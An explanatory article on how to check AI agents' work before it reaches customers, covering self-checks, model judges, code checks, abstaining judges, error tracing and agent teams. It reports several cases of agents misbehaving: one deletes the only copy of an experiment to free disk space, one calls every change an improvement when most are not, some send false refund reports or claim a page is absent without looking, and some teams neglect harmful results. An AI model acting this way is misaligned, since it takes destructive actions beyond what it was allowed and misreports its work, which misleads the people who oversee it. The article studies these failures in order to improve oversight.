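Learning from checks and repairs led to higher success rates on TerminalBench for all three models, probably because it gave them practice with the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. A teacher that begins its own solution may never make those mistakes. In a further test with the smallest model, the success rate was 33.3% when the teacher continued from that model's solutions and 29.2% when it continued from solutions the teacher had written.

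Training on checks and repairs also carried over better to a different set of programming tasks. Training on complete teacher runs lowered the three models' success rates on these tasks by 6 to 26 points. Training on checks and repairs lowered the smallest model's rate by 2.2 points and raised the other two models' rates by 2.2 and 4.3 points.

The average gain of 12.7 points on TerminalBench included 5.5 points from better first solutions and 7.2 from the work that followed. The breakdown does not show whether the trained models found more errors or just repaired more of those they found. The trained models changed a correct solution to an incorrect one in fewer than 2% of runs.

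## What should decide whether an agent's output is accepted

When the command-line agents checked their own work, they missed some errors and left others unfixed. A pipeline may repeat this kind of check many times before anything reaches a customer, so the remaining errors can add up.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the shop's agent handles a return in ten steps, such as finding the order, reading the policy and calling the refund tool, and gets each step wrong 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

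0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now suppose that the agent checks every step, catches 61% of its errors and repairs half of those, which are about the rates that Luo and colleagues measured. It then removes 0.61 × 0.5, or about 30%, of its errors, and the share of error-free runs rises to

(1 − 0.05 × 0.695)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The share would be 82% if the agent repaired every error it caught, and 78% if it caught every error but still repaired only half.

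The calculation assumes that checking does no harm. If the agent also spoiled 1% of its correct steps after false alarms, only 64% of runs would be error-free, and at 1.6% the checks would bring no benefit. The calculation also assumes that a single uncorrected error ruins the run, and that rates from difficult programming tasks hold for ordinary steps.

Real errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. The 60% still holds if 5% is the chance of making a first mistake, but many of the other runs will then contain a string of errors. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

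An early check can prevent later errors, while a final check may come too late. In one of these runs, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. The shop therefore has reason to check the agent's work before the agent calls the refund tool, and again before it writes to the customer.

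Adding a second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checks each miss a share q of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If each check misses 39% of errors (q = 39%), about 15% of errors get past both checks if their misses are unrelated, and 27% do if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, 39% get past and the second check adds nothing. This would happen if both judges took "pending" to mean "paid".

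Different models can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, the model that returns only probabilities, with three other low-priced judges, and those three repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors (cited in Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge*).

### When the work does not show whether it succeeded

A second check can also use different information from the first. Park and Choi (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, using an agent that edited a web app's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: whether the page had a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text.

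The agent proposed one change per cycle for six cycles, and a gate then kept or undid each change. One gate relied on the agent's own report. Another was a stronger model that read the complete files, the change and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions can put people off. The last gate accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

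Each gate ran three times, for a total of 54 changes. The agent called every change an improvement, but 56% of them brought either no gain or a loss. The pages started at about 33 sign-ups on average.

| Gate | Accepts a change that brings no gain | Rejects a real gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
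| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge's percentages come from very few cases. It accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain and rejected three of the eight that did. One change it accepted added a styled banner and a list of benefits, which made the page larger, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how strongly size affected the simulated users.

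The same judge made no such errors on a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. The judge could check all five in the files. The gate that relied on the agent's report did badly here too, since half of the changes it accepted made no improvement.

Two rows of the table follow from how the gates were designed. The self-report gate accepted any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason, so in practice it could not reject anything. The gate based on sign-ups could not accept a change that failed its own test. The informative result is how differently the strong judge performed on the two tasks.

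Even that contrast comes from a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per gate. The users were simulated, and different weights for the four features would have given different error rates. Park and Choi also replaced the main measure they had registered in advance. The original measure counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect, and on that measure all three gates had an error rate of zero.

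An external measure can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would increase the number of unverified sign-ups. The table lists this rejection as an error, although a shop owner might well agree with the judge. Real sales figures are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a gate that accepts only changes that immediately raise sales would reject some good changes and all routine maintenance.

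When the prompt includes the order record, the refund check resembles the second task, because the judge can read the status. The judge may still reach the wrong verdict, as the one-step judges on tau2-bench did when they failed to use the task specification. Without the record, the judge can only assess whether the message sounds plausible.

### Separating the worker from the checker

Developers' guidance already partly separates producing work from judging it, as in Anthropic's evaluator-optimizer loop. According to Park and Choi, Anthropic's 2025 guidance for long-running agents recommends progress files and a list that marks each feature as passing or failing, so the next session starts from that list. They also describe a recent feature of agent platforms in which a separate small model decides after every turn whether the agent has met its goal.

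A separate checker model usually sees only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent writes that a refund has gone through without having opened the order record, nothing in the conversation contradicts the claim. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, and a checker that reads only the transcript hasn't checked the outcome.

A checker with its own access to the outcome can give very simple feedback. In a further test by Park and Choi, the gate based on sign-ups reported only whether it had accepted the change and gave no numbers. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also received the numbers. With three runs of each version, the difference could easily be chance.

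### Checking what the agent looked up

A log of tool calls also provides evidence that does not depend on how the agent describes its work. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents without using a model. A program compares the log with a written contract that specifies what the agent must look up, which sources it may use and the latest date its evidence may have. The system drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it.

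In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on a company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The agent answered that no such page existed and cited other documents to support this. The page did exist, and it was among eleven items that the contract required the agent to check, but the agent had never opened it.

Kimi-K2.6 rated the agent's response 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 rated it 0.85. GroundEval gave it 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search. For questions about whether something is absent, the combined score is

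S = (0.3 × answer + 0.7 × search) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate at which tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. The agent broke none, so its score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

The two judges had seen only the question and the written response, not the log or the correct answer. The case shows that good prose can hide an incomplete search, but it doesn't show that a judge with the log would have missed the problem. GroundEval also had the correct answer, so it could have rejected the response without checking the search.

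An agent can also open the right record and report it incorrectly. The shop's agent could read "pending", write "Your refund has gone through" and still pass any test of what it had looked up. Nearly all the false reports in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* came after the agent had checked the system. A program can catch this mistake only if it also compares the status with the agent's claim, which must be in a form the program can read.

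GroundEval does not assess style, persuasiveness or other matters of taste. It also can't detect evidence that a developer placed in the prompt, because the agent made no tool call to get it. If the run used to draft the contract never accessed a particular system, the person reviewing the contract has to notice that a requirement is missing.

The rules can also be debatable. One question was whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion. The agent concluded that she could have, because she had attended a meeting with the two people involved. Under the contract, this answer was wrong because her role had no access to meeting transcripts. A program will apply that rule consistently, but access to transcripts may still be the wrong test of what someone could have known.

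### What each check catches and misses

No single check covers every kind of claim, so a pipeline's designers have to choose checks based on the errors they expect and the harm of missing them.

| Check | What it catches best | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh context | Errors excused because the work appeared as the model's own | One model call | Mistakes the model makes again when checking |
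| Different model | Mistakes specific to the author | One call, possibly to a more expensive model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Comparison by code | Wrong amounts, dates and statuses | Very little per check, plus the work of writing and maintaining rules | Claims that do not correspond to a field |
| Judge that searches or abstains | Errors in cases where the judge is uncertain | Labelled examples, searches and a way to handle undecided cases | Confident mistakes |
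| Human review | Unusual cases and faulty rules | A person's time for every case | Whatever the reviewer cannot see or overlooks |

Having a model check its work in a fresh context is the easiest change to make. Doing so largely removed models' leniency towards their own patches, but the small models that checked their answers about medical images this way still accepted most of their mistakes.

Having a different model check the output helps when the two models have different weaknesses, as when GPT-6 Astra's tests exposed faults in Claude Fable 5.1's simulation code. Li and colleagues paid about $12.18 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra and $0.044 for Jev, while Jev's accuracy was only 1.7 percentage points lower across their main tests. The accuracy gap was much wider in mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to work out the answer rather than read it from the text.

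Code is the obvious choice for checking the refund status. A program can read the payment field just before the message is sent and block the words "gone through" unless the field contains "completed". Free text makes this harder because the agent could make the same claim in many ways, and a model that converts the message into fields may change its meaning. The shop can avoid this problem by having the program write the sentence about the payment and the agent write the rest.

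### Judges that search or abstain

Some claims have no matching field, and a judge has to interpret them. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system that uses a judge's verdict only when the judge is sufficiently certain. It works as follows:

1. The judge decides whether an answer is correct. The system calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts.
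2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system uses the verdict.
3. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge decide again.
4. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system uses the new verdict. If not, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

The thresholds come from cases with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, the system counts the verdicts it would have used and how many of them were wrong. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate at 95% confidence, and picks the pair that settles the most cases while keeping this limit below a chosen target. If all m verdicts were right, the limit is

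1 − 0.05^(1/m),

so a 5% target needs at least 59 verdicts without a mistake.

In the tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and question set. One of the judges, Qwen3-8B, had also written some of the answers, and the table shows how many of those it could rule on at each target.

| Questions | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
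|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 82% |
| PopQA | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% |

At the 5% target, no judge in the study settled more than 21% of cases on any collection, so people would have had to handle at least 79%. The judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably settle more. Searching helped a great deal. Without searching, Qwen3-8B could rule on only 7% of its answers on Natural Questions with a 20% target.

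The proof behind the guarantee applies to thresholds chosen in advance, but the system tries many pairs and keeps the best, which favours pairs that did well by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When the team repeated the web searches three months later, many results had changed, but the error rates remained below the targets.

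The source of the labels also matters. In the main results, Qwen2.5-7B labelled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers, and three of the four judges were newer Qwen models. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns against labelling and auditing data with the same model, and notes that even models from different companies can share preferences. If the labelling model and the judge make the same mistake, the judge's wrong verdict counts as correct.

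The limit also applies to both kinds of error combined, so a judge with a low overall error rate can still accept most false messages, as the hypothetical refund judge in the opening section does. A shop that mainly wants to stop false messages should set its thresholds by the share of accepted messages that are false.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertain cases can go to another model instead of straight to a person. Li and colleagues had Jev choose the better of two responses and passed the choice to GPT-6 Astra when Jev was unsure. On 1,610 pairs that they had not used to set the uncertainty threshold, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

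The savings shrink when the questions are hard for the cheap judge. On two new collections, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The combined system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on these collections, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the cost.

This method fails when the weaker judge is wrong but confident. Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong response was more elaborately written than the right one. On free prose with no reference text, every model judge performed close to chance but was still confident. If the weaker judge has no order record, it may therefore confidently accept a well-written but false refund message, which would then never reach the stronger judge.

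A person can question the record, phone the bank or notice that a rule doesn't fit the case. Whether this is worth the cost depends on the chance p that the output is wrong, the loss L if a wrong output gets through and the cost c of a review. If the reviewer catches every error, review pays when

p × L > c.

If a false refund message costs the shop £25 in complaints and a review costs £1, the shop should review any message with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The threshold rises if reviewers miss errors. The word-counting detector described earlier could help choose which messages to review, provided the shop first tests it on messages of its own.

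### Tracing an error to its step

A check that sends work back for repair is more useful if it can identify what went wrong, but current models often fail to do this. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each agent run, then tested whether six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find it. The best results were 26.8% of first mistakes found in software tasks and 32.3% in computer-use tasks.

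Other collections give similar results. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on shorter runs, averaging 7.6 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the faulty step most often, in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models found only 11.6% of them on average.

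These rates are partly due to Liu and colleagues removing the runs on which four screening models all agreed. Human annotators also found the task difficult, initially agreeing on the faulty step 77.9% of the time. In CatchBench, which uses 126 failed runs from another collection, methods found the faulty step in 5% to 45% of runs, compared with 12% for choosing at random.

A more structured search can help find the faulty step in a run. *FALAT* (2026) traces how steps depend on one another, and its best version found the faulty step in 46.0% of automatically generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. The best single model without this search found it in 38.8% and 18.9%.

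Training can help more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes in agents' runs, and it found them better than the six leading models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. A pipeline that can run several attempts may therefore not need to repair a faulty one.

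Finding and correcting an agent's error does not always lead it to the right answer. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) took 141 failed attempts at questions about proteins, replaced false claims with corrections backed by sources, and let the agent continue from that point. The agent then reached the right answer in 65 cases (46.1%). The rate was 36.1% for factual errors. Some of these successes may have come from the new attempt rather than the correction, since the agent regenerated all the later steps.

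### Checks by teams of agents

A pipeline can also divide the work among several agents and have them review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that selects which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for detecting cases and a limit on costs, but no program could meet both.

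With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. With Claude Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. The second task was to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points, so a stronger model did not reliably make a safer team.

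Reviews did not reliably close these gaps, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. A reviewer had to approve each part before the programmer could finish it.

The most dependable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent responsible for the finished system and able to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. It did the same for most models on the recommender task, but left an 8-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

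The teams' records suggest why ordinary review fell short. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This is a statistical association, and another model did the labelling with access to each run's outcome. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender.

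Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments measured how agents balanced safety against cost and used only Claude models, so they don't show how well a team would check facts. But a refund pipeline could divide responsibility in the same way. One agent might confirm that the customer is owed £40, another that the refund tool accepted the request, and a third that the message is polite and complete. All three could approve their own part without reading the payment status. The results suggest making one agent responsible for whether the message is true, and giving it access to the order record and the authority to stop the message.
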